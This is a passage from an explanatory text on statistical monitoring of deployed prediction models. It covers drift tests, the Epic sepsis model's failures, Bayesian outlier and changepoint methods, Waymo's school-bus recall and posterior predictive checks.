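| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | correct | error | error | correct | error | error | error |
| Wealth | 0.60 | 1.56 | 4.06 | 2.43 | 6.33 | 16.45 | 42.77 |

With a limit of 20, the test signals on the seventh case.

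The best stake depends on which failure the team wants to catch. If the team tolerates an error rate of 3% and wants to catch a rise to 6%, the best stake is about 1.03. Each error then doubles the wealth, and each correct decision reduces it by 3%. At this stake, a model that errs 6% of the time sets off the drift alarm after about 250 cases.

A long run of good performance also slows this test. After 1,000 cases at an error rate of 2%, the gambler typically has less than a ten-millionth of a unit left, and a rise to 6% would then take about 1,650 cases to detect. Restarting the bets at intervals fixes this, but the one-in-20 limit then applies to each restart rather than to the model's lifetime. Batches of errors also cause trouble, as they do on a control chart. One bad record that spoils ten decisions in a row would multiply the gambler's wealth by about 1,000.

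Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a related test in 2022, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The test computes an upper bound on the model's risk before deployment and a lower bound on its average risk since, which holds at all times simultaneously. It signals when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a set tolerance. The bounds are wide because they assume nothing about the kind of drift. With 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment and a 2.5% chance that the bound is wrong, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) adds 4.3 percentage points, so a model with a measured error rate of 2% gets an upper bound of 6.3%. Zhang and colleagues replace Hoeffding's bound with one that uses betting.

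### Why inputs alone are not enough

All these tests need outcomes, because a test that uses only inputs cannot detect concept drift. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients have a fever both before and after some change, but the share of feverish patients who have bacterial sepsis falls from 20% to 5%. A test that uses only temperatures gets data from the same distribution in both periods, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in each. In symbols, if $\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ equals 1 when the test signals and 0 otherwise, its expected value depends only on $P(x)$, which has not changed. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore do no better than chance, catching such a change 5% of the time.

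Besides temperatures, the proof covers a model's scores, its stated confidence and its disagreements with other models. These are all functions of $x$, so watching them cannot help either.

If the inputs do change, a test can detect that, but the new inputs are equally compatible with outcomes that follow the old relation and outcomes that don't. A method that doesn't use outcomes gives the same answer in both cases, so it can be right in general only if another assumption rules one of them out.

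### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

Most drift does little harm, but a test with enough data will detect any of it. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9%. An ordinary test would have an 80% chance of detecting that drop after about 370,000 cases, which is about a year of cases for a model that handles 1,000 a day. Heinrichs therefore tests whether accuracy has changed by more than a tolerated amount. Dolin and colleagues similarly recommend testing first for a change in the data and then, separately, for a loss of performance beyond a set threshold. The second test requires outcomes, which are usually scarce, and several recent methods are designed to work with few or none.

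Zhang and colleagues' method combines a few true labels with many guessed ones. A second model guesses the outcome of every unlabelled case, and the monitor scores the deployed model against those guesses. The labelled cases show how far off the guesses are. Suppose the deployed model's error rate is 6% when scored against the guesses on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 labelled cases, its error rate is 5% against the guesses but 8% against the true labels. The method adds the difference to the first figure, giving an estimate of $6+(8-5)=9\%$. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, although a bad one makes it less precise. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on image classification, on a language model whose answers another language model graded, and on a telecommunications receiver.

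The limit on false alarms, which they describe as free of assumptions, holds for any second model and any kind of drift, but only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases. Hospitals mostly confirm diagnoses in patients already suspected of having the disease, and those patients are not a random sample.

Other methods use no current outcomes. In Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, a second model predicts the size of the deployed model's error on each case, and the monitor tracks the share of cases with a predicted error above some threshold. The researchers tested this on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, by training models with most of the cases of one kind removed and then gradually putting those cases back. The error predictors were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error, but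 they were still useful for sorting cases. They flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases, and usually less than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false alarms, though occasionally as many as 40% were.

The limit on false alarms holds only if the share of all cases that the predictor wrongly marks as high-error does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments. The assumption does not protect against missed alarms. The method could not detect the change in what a fever means, because every patient would get the same predicted error as before.

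*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* monitors a model by measuring disagreement among its plausible predictions. The model's last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case, and the monitor draws many sets of alternative predictions from that range. On held-out data from before deployment, the monitor records the largest share of cases on which any set contradicts the model's main predictions, and it repeats this many times. It raises an alarm when the largest disagreement on new data exceeds, say, 95% of those recorded values, which gives a 5% false alarm rate if the inputs have not changed. The tests included heart-disease data from different hospitals and a hospital dataset for predicting death within 14 days.

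The method assumes that plausible alternative versions of the model disagree more where the main model is failing. This is reasonable for unfamiliar patients, but it would not hold for familiar-looking patients with a new disease, because all the versions could agree and be wrong.

Leest and colleagues' music-streaming experiment showed that a wrong guess about the source of a shift can badly distort an estimate. They look for the missing information in the data pipeline, using records of failed joins and stale tables to reproduce the same faults in old data with known outcomes. This generally improved their performance estimates, but it works only for the parts of the pipeline that keep such records.

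### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even complete outcome data can mislead, because clinicians act on a model's predictions to stop them from coming true, and this changes the labels later used to score the model. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call this the problem of confounding medical interventions.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients as likely to return to hospital within a month, and 300 of them would do so if nobody intervened. The model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, is then 30%. Clinicians give 800 of these patients a follow-up appointment, which prevents half of the returns among them. Only 180 patients come back, so the model's value seems to be 18%. If clinicians later trust the model less and follow up only 200 patients, 270 come back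 and the value seems to have risen to 27%. But if the true value falls to 20% at the same time, 180 patients come back, and a chart of the observed value shows no change from 18% even though the true value has fallen by a third.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared ways to correct for this, using a simulated model of hospital readmission. They combined three definitions of acceptable performance with two sources of data to make six monitoring procedures, all of which track evidence with cumulative sums. Negative predictive value, which also appears in the table, is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome.

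| What must hold | With randomised follow-up | With clinicians deciding on follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average positive and negative predictive values stay above set levels | Every patient needs some chance of each treatment | As with randomisation; the records must also account for clinicians' choices, and a preliminary study must estimate those choices |
| The same values stay above set levels in each subgroup | As for the averages | As for the averages |
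| Predicted risks are no more extreme than true risks in any subgroup | No such requirement | The records must account for clinicians' choices; no preliminary study |

The procedures for predictive values reweight the patients. A patient who had a 10% chance of getting no follow-up, and got none, counts as ten patients, standing in for nine similar patients who did get follow-up. Reweighting fails when that chance is zero, and the chance approaches zero when clinicians trust the model completely. The procedures for extreme risks avoid the weights by adding up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes under the treatment each patient received.

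In each of the twelve simulated scenarios, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed suddenly after 500 patients. The scenarios differed in the size of the change, the treatment it affected and which patients it affected. Each procedure had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. Checking for extreme risks was consistently the most powerful of the corrected approaches, especially for small changes or changes confined to a few patients. Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients who got an appointment and slowed it when the change affected those who didn't, because randomisation left fewer patients without an appointment.

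Feng and colleagues also ran an uncorrected procedure, whose speed was erratic. It was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, but only because the observed positive predictive value had already fallen when clinicians started using the model. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

They thought the check for extreme risks, with clinicians free to decide, was a reasonable choice for their case. It depends on the records containing everything that influences both the clinician's decision and the outcome, but a doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and not write it down. An alarm from this check does not by itself establish drift, because the model may have been badly calibrated from the start.

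### The Epic Sepsis Model before the pandemic

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model to predict sepsis. The first version was a logistic regression that used the same coefficients at every hospital. It gave every patient a new score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

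A University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. According to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which the team published in 2021, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, less than twice the 7% that random flagging would find. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

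At Michigan, the Epic model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a similar pooled AUC of 0.65 in three studies with more than 900,000 cases, though results varied widely between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* looked at specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alarm doesn't go off, in two county emergency departments. It found that an alarm going off at random would have had a similar specificity.

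The pandemic can't explain the Michigan figures, because the data there end in October 2019. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports two explanations from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. When the Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted, the AUC fell to 0.63. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong under that definition.

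Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order often means a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one.

No drift test would have found this fault. A team that began monitoring in December 2018 would have used the model's performance in its first months as the baseline, and that performance could have stayed the same afterwards. The fault had been in the definition of the outcome since the model was designed. Retraining on more billing codes would have preserved it, and in that respect it was a paradigm failure.

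### The pandemic and the switching-off

The data certainly drifted in the spring of 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems and aligned the records by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them (9%) triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, and 1,363 (21%) triggered one. The number of patients had fallen by 35%, while alerts had risen by 43%.

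The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients in worse condition.

A control chart would have caught the change early. With limits based on the eight weeks before the first case, it would have signalled at about 9.9%, and the share reached 10.6% in the first full week after that case. Staff at the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported too many alerts. The chart might have given about two weeks' notice, though one hospital's figures are noisier than the combined figures for 24.

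It is harder to say whether the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, call them spurious and say the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, and it is plausible because COVID-19 gave many people a fever without a bacterial infection. But the letter gives no figures, and the 24-hospital count did not measure accuracy. An alarm that was working as before would probably also send more alerts in hospitals full of very sick people.

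The answer also depends on the definition of sepsis. A patient whose organs are failing because of a virus can meet the usual clinical criteria for sepsis, so the alert may be correct. It may also be useless, because the hospital's response to an alert is designed for bacterial infections and the staff already know that the patient has COVID-19. Switching the alarm off could therefore be sensible even if its accuracy had not changed.

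Reviewing patients' records could have helped settle whether accuracy had changed. If the share of correct alerts had fallen from 12% to 5%, the betting test would have needed about 100 reviewed alerts to detect the drop, or about two days of alerts at an average hospital in the group. The reviewers would first have had to agree on whether COVID-19 counted as sepsis, and then wait to see which patients developed sepsis.

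### The current version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses decision trees. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hospital now trains the model on its own patients, and that it predicts sepsis under Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

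In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients whom the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the old version's share. The improvement fits the view that the original definition was the problem, but doesn't prove it, because Epic also changed the algorithm and introduced local training.

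False alarms remain common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Scoring each prediction instead of each hospital stay also makes the model look much worse. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, found an AUC of 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A team that switched from per-stay to per-prediction scoring would see an apparent collapse in performance even though the model had not changed.

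The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a limit set for one hospital could be useless at another. The systems also differed in how many cases the model could not score reliably. Epic advises against using first-hour scores for patients who have not yet had a blood count, and at Michigan following that advice excluded 30% of the visits with sepsis.

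Using the new version can also distort its evaluation, this time in its favour. The study counted patients as sepsis cases only if they had a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction. During the study, clinicians received alerts only from the new version while the old one ran in the background, so the comparison may favour the new version. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded frequency of sepsis stayed close to its historical level in all four systems, which suggests that the effect was small. But cases that clinicians missed could have offset extra cases that alerts prompted.

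These criteria also miss patients with sepsis whom nobody suspected of having an infection. If the model gives such a patient a low score, the study counts that as a correct prediction. To find these patients, physicians would have to review a random sample of records, including those of patients the model did not flag.

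## Telling an outlier from a lasting change

One extreme reading can trigger a control chart or drift test, and the people monitoring the process then have to decide whether to expect more such readings. If the process goes on as before, the reading was an outlier. Otherwise, the process may have jumped to a new level or begun a steady climb. *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models* (Oakley, 2019) gives an example from intensive care, where a sudden surge in urine output after heart surgery may come from a blocked catheter and mean nothing, or may mean that the patient's kidneys are recovering.

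### What the second reading adds

Suppose readings normally vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and one comes in at 4. That is far too high to be ordinary noise, but outliers and jumps can both be almost any size, so they are about equally likely to produce a 4. By Bayes' rule, the reading leaves the odds between them about the same. If outliers were nine times as common as jumps, the chance of a jump is still only about one in ten.

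The next reading is more informative because the two explanations predict different values for it. After an outlier, it comes from the old distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. After a jump, it depends on the new level. If any new level was equally likely beforehand, the first reading puts that level at 4, give or take 1, and the second reading adds scatter of its own, so it has mean 4 and variance 2. For a second reading of $y$, the likelihood ratio is

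$$\frac{p(y\mid\text{jump})}{p(y\mid\text{outlier})}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\exp\left(\frac{y^2}{2}-\frac{(y-4)^2}{4}\right)$$

A second reading of 3.8 favours a lasting shift by about 950 to 1, and one of 0.2 favours an outlier by about 50 to 1. Even if outliers are nine times as common as lasting shifts, a second reading of 3.8 still puts the odds of a lasting shift at about 100 to 1. A second reading of about 1.8 favours neither, so the team has to wait for a third.

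The calculation assumes that an outlier's cause affects only one reading. If a blocked catheter distorts two in a row, the second will look like proof of a lasting change.

### Four running probabilities

In the 1970s the statisticians P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens turned this reasoning into a forecasting method, the multiprocess model. It treats each reading $x_t$ as a level $\mu_t$ plus noise, and lets the level climb or fall with a slope $\beta_t$:

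$$x_t=\mu_t+\nu_t,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\beta_t+\omega_t,\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{t-1}+\zeta_t$$

In the steady state, all three random terms, $\nu_t$, $\omega_t$ and $\zeta_t$, are small. A large $\nu_t$ is an outlier, a large $\omega_t$ is a change of level, and a large $\zeta_t$ is a change of slope. Each state $j$ has a starting probability $\pi_j$, and after a reading $x_t$ its probability is proportional to $\pi_j\,p_j(x_t)$, where $p_j(x_t)$ is the density of that reading under state $j$. Later readings change the probabilities for earlier ones.

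The table continues the example, with starting probabilities of 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%. The level and slope start at 0, and the large random terms have a standard deviation of 10. Each row gives the probable explanation of the first reading.

| Readings so far | Steady state | Outlier | Level change | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 56% | 19% | 19% |
| 4, then 3.8 | under 1% | 2% | 87% | 11% |
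| 4, then 0.2 | 10% | 89% | 1% | under 1% |
| 4, then 8 | under 1% | 2% | 3% | 94% |

With four possible states for every reading, 20 readings have more than a trillion possible histories. Practical versions therefore keep only the 16 combinations of states for the latest two readings and merge them into four before the next reading arrives.

Smith and West applied the method to kidney-transplant patients in 1983. Doctors judge a transplanted kidney largely by the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidney should remove. One odd result may be a laboratory error, but a recovery that turns into a steady decline can mean that the body is rejecting the organ. The model gave doctors a running probability that something had changed, along with the type of change. A report in the *British Medical Journal* the same year described how it had been used successfully to detect rejection.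 To use it for other patients, its developers had to allow for missing and unevenly spaced readings, because hospitals run fewer tests once the risk seems low. Long gaps between tests also delay the second reading that the method depends on.

Oakley's thesis illustrates the probabilities with a heart-surgery patient whose urine output jumped at hour 25. The forecast for hour 26 was about 0.3 ml per kilogram of body weight if the jump was an outlier, 1.1 if the level had changed and 3.0 if the slope had changed (converted from the thesis's logarithmic scale). The reading was about 0.3, as expected for an outlier. Output jumped again at hour 71, but the next reading suggested a lasting change.

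### West's cumulative Bayes factors

West later proposed a simpler scheme, which runs one model and compares it with an alternative only to see whether it is still working. West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, extended the scheme to a wide class of forecasting models. The comparison uses a Bayes factor, which for a single reading is

$$H_t=\frac{p_0(x_t)}{p_1(x_t)}$$

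where $p_0$ is the density under the usual model and $p_1$ the density under the alternative. Multiplying the factors of all readings so far would make the monitor sluggish. Ten readings that each favour the usual model by 2 to 1 together favour it by 1,024 to 1, and an extreme eleventh reading might not outweigh them. West's cumulative factor therefore discards past evidence in the model's favour and keeps the evidence against it:

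$$L_t=H_t\,\min(1,\,L_{t-1})$$

The monitor signals when $L_t$ falls below a threshold. It can also signal when $L_t$ has stayed below 1 for too many readings, which catches slow deterioration. In logarithms, the threshold rule is a kind of cumulative-sum chart, a connection Harrison and Veerapen (1994) worked out in *A bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums*.

Oakley uses a threshold of $\exp(-2)$, about 0.135, or odds of about 7.4 to 1 against the usual model. If the alternative model's mean is two standard deviations higher, a reading $e$ standard deviations above the forecast has $H_t=\exp(2-2e)$. A reading of 1.6 gives a factor of 0.30, which is too high to trigger a signal. A second reading of 1.6 lowers the product to 0.09, and the monitor signals.

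With these settings, any single reading above 2 also sets off the alarm. An undisturbed process produces such a reading about 2.3% of the time, so it would cause at least one false alarm every 44 readings on average. For hourly readings, that is more than one every two days per patient. The odds threshold is a poor guide to how often the alarm will go off by mistake, even though it sounds strict.

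When one extreme reading triggers the signal, the scheme leaves it out of the forecasts in case it is an outlier. The scheme also widens the uncertainty about the level and slope, in case the reading marks a lasting change. A settled model might give each new reading a weight of 10%, so it would need seven readings to move halfway to a new level. If the standard deviation for the level widens to 10, the next reading gets a weight of 99%. The forecasts can then move to a new level at once, or stay at the old one if the readings return to it.

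*Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models* (Billio, Casarin and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of monitoring to data in which each observation is a table of numbers.

### The time since the last change

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible time since the process last changed. (Fearnhead and Liu independently published a similar method the same year.) Let $r_t$ be the number of readings between the last change and the current reading. With each new reading it either grows by one or drops to zero. The algorithm updates all the possibilities together:

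$$P(r_t,x_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_t\mid r_{t-1})\;p(x_t\mid r_t,x_{1:t-1})\;P(r_{t-1},x_{1:t-1})$$

The first factor in the sum is the prior chance of a change, which is often a constant such as 1% per reading. The second is the density of the new reading, given the data since the supposed change. The last carries over from the previous step. Dividing each sum by the total over all values of $r_t$ gives the probabilities. The list of possible change times grows by one with every reading, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping those with very little probability, as *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) explains. The forecast is an average over the times that remain.

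The basic version has no category for outliers. Suppose a process has run at 0 for a long time, the chance of a change is 1% per reading, and new levels have a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 8 is followed by one of 0.2. Noise almost never produces an 8, so the algorithm assigns over 99.9% probability to two separate changes, one before each reading. It then estimates the level from the 0.2 alone and discards the long run of readings at 0.

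One remedy is to add the missing category for outliers. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) does this for satellite images of forests, where a cloud can spoil a single image but felling trees causes a lasting change.

Another remedy is to limit how much any one reading can count. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) points out that ordinary Bayesian updating is sensitive to outliers when the model is wrong. It replaces the usual formula for the probability of a parameter value $\theta$ with

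$$\pi(\theta)\exp\Bigl\{-\omega\sum_i \ell(x_i,\theta)\Bigr\}$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the starting probability, $\ell$ is a penalty for each reading's misfit and $\omega$ sets how fast the data outweigh the starting probability. Bayes' rule is the special case in which $\omega=1$ and $\ell=-\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$. For normal data that penalty grows with the square of the distance, so extreme readings dominate.

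*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) presents the first robust version of the online algorithm. It uses a penalty that levels off, which in effect weights each reading by its own density raised to a small power $\beta$. With normal data and $\beta=0.25$, a reading one standard deviation from the centre gets 88% of the full weight, one at four standard deviations gets 14%, and one at eight gets 0.03%. This weighting probably slows the response to real changes, because the first readings after a change are extreme too.

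### Waymo and the school buses

After a repair, the question becomes whether a fall in errors will last. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly passed school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped with red lights flashing or stop arms out. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo attributed the errors to a software release of 20 August. The release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

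Waymo treated this as a local fault. It installed a fix in all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 of them.

Cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, according to the school district's letter to Waymo of 20 November (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November. TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe* dates another to 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. (13 December was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong.) These five bring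 the total to 24, which matches the count in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The school weeks in the table are approximate and leave out a week at Thanksgiving and two at Christmas.

| Period | School weeks | Violations | Per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 19 August to 4 November | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| During the rollout: 5 to 17 November | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
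| After the update: 18 November to 13 January | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The rate was about a fifth lower after the update than before it. But there were so few violations that the 95% interval runs from a fall of nearly 80% to more than a doubling, even if the violations were independent. The two-week rollout adds to the uncertainty, because only some cars had the new software during that time. The rate fell by about a third if those weeks count as "before", but rose by about an eighth if they count as "after".

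The figures can still rule out a very successful repair. At the old rate, five school weeks would bring about 6.4 violations, and a repair that prevented 90% of them would leave about 0.6. Five occurred. Taking the old rate as known, that count is about 300 times as likely if the repair had no effect as if it prevented 90% of violations. It is only 1.3 times as likely if the repair had no effect as if it halved them, so the figures hardly distinguish those two cases.

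The old rate is uncertain. If all 14 early violations came after the faulty release spread in mid-September, the rate with that software was nearly two a week, and the update roughly halved it. But Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the 19 Austin violations either had another cause or did not lead to a citation.

The number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met would measure exposure better than the number of school weeks. The closest figure is NHTSA's October 2025 estimate that the whole fleet drove about two million miles a week, which doesn't separate out Austin. If Waymo was expanding in Austin, violations per mile fell by more than violations per week.

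The same gap weakens the comparisons with human drivers. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", and about 98% of people ticketed that autumn did not get a second ticket. But a person drives one car, while every Waymo car runs the same software, so the fleet has many more chances to repeat a violation. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Testing either claim would require knowing the number of violations per stopped bus.

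The violation on 12 January may have had a different cause from the recalled fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had not yet determined the cause when it published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November correction could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this violation. The NTSB also lists a violation on 14 January, just outside the period in the table.

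In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The rate could still have fallen. If the count runs from August 2025 to the start of the inquiry, it covers about 13 school weeks before the end of the rollout and 35 after it. Even if the update had halved the rate, about 57% of the incidents would have come afterwards. The fleet has also grown, to 4,488 vehicles by late November 2026, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

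Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If Waymo's statement is complete, it covers about 20 school weeks, and the rule of three puts the current rate below about 0.15 citations a week. That would be a large and lasting fall from the 1.3 violations a week in Austin alone, but it would have come months after the recall, so a later change may have caused it. If incidents stopped when citations did, most of the incidents after the update happened between November and March, in about as many school weeks as there were before the update. The weekly rate would then have fallen little, if at all, until the spring.

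### Explanations nobody listed

A comparison between "the update worked" and "the update failed" leaves out the possibility that a remote assistant made a mistake. Multiprocess models and Bayes factors have the same limitation, because they compare only the explanations that someone listed in advance. The probabilities of those explanations always add up to 100%, so even if all of them are wrong, the least bad one can look almost certain.

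Suppose the first reading is 4, as before, but the second is −4. The calculation from the start of the section now favours an outlier over a jump by about 4,200 to 1. Yet if the first reading was an outlier and the process is back to normal, the chance of a second reading at least that far from 0 is only about one in 16,000. A more likely explanation is that the readings have become more scattered, which the calculation did not include. Noticing this requires a check of how well the data fit the favoured explanation on its own, without comparing it to a stated alternative.

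## Checking whether a model could have produced the data

The best explanation on a list can still be a bad one, so people also need a way to test a model on its own. A predictive check simulates data from the model and compares them with the real data. If the simulations rarely resemble the real data, at least one of the model's assumptions is probably wrong.

### Estimation and criticism

The statistician George Box set out a theory of such checks in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He argued that scientists alternate between two kinds of inference. In estimation, they assume that the model is right and work out its unknown numbers. In criticism, they ask whether the model is right. Each uses one factor of the same formula:

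$$p(y,\theta\mid A)=p(\theta\mid y,A)\;p(y\mid A)$$

Here $y$ is the data, $\theta$ the unknown numbers and $A$ the model's assumptions, which for Box include the prior distribution of $\theta$. The first factor on the right is the posterior distribution, which gives the estimates. It cannot reveal a bad assumption, because it is calculated as if every assumption were true. The second factor is the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible dataset before any data are observed. Data that are very improbable under it are evidence against the assumptions.

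Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, gives an example with ten trials and a prior belief that the success rate is around 20%. Three successes are no cause for concern, since outcomes at least as improbable as that have a total probability of 42%. For eight successes, that probability is only 0.13%. Combining the prior with the eight successes would still produce an estimated success rate of about 40%, which fits neither the prior belief nor the data.

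If the prior allows only one value of $\theta$, the check becomes an ordinary significance test. The control chart for the 2% model repeats such a test every day, and Box described industrial quality control as continuous criticism.

### Simulating from the fitted model

Prior predictive checks are of little use when the prior is vague. If an analyst treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the model gives every possible number of errors in 200 cases the same probability, so no number can be surprising. The usual alternative is the posterior predictive check, which fits the model to the data before simulating from it. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, write its p-value as

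$$p_B=\Pr\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\bigr)=\int \Pr\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid\theta\bigr)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

where $y^{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated dataset of the same size as the real one. The test quantity $T$ is any number that an analyst can compute from a dataset, such as the count of errors. In practice the analyst estimates $p_B$ by simulation:

1. Draw a value of $\theta$ from the posterior distribution.
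2. Simulate a full dataset using that value.
3. Compute $T$ for the simulated dataset.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and find the share of simulations in which $T$ is at least as large as in the real data.

The same simulations can be used for any number of test quantities, and Gelman and colleagues also recommend plotting them. One of their examples models deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the death rate rises ever faster with age. An overall measure of misfit gave a borderline p-value of 6.3%, but a plot showed that the model fitted noticeably worse at older ages.

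The method also works for models that are not Bayesian. If a deployed model gives each patient a probability of sepsis, an analyst can simulate outcomes directly from those probabilities. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) describes how social network researchers came to rely on such simulations. Some of their fitted models matched the real networks on average, but only because they produced a mixture of two kinds of network, neither of which looked like the real ones.

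### Ten errors in 200 cases

Suppose a supplier promises that a model will have an error rate of 5%, and the model makes ten errors in its first 200 cases. The errors fall on cases 141 to 144, 147, 148, 150, 153, 154 and 156. The assumptions to check are that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate.

Ten or more errors occur in 55% of simulations run at the promised rate of 5%, so the ten observed errors are consistent with that rate. For a posterior predictive check, the analyst instead estimates the rate from the 200 cases. A uniform prior gives a beta posterior with parameters 11 and 191 and a mean of 5.4%. Three test quantities give very different results.

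| Test quantity | Real data | Simulations at least as high | Assumption examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 10 | 59% | Almost none, since the rate was fitted to this number |
| Errors in cases 101 to 200 | 10 | 8% | The rate is constant over time |
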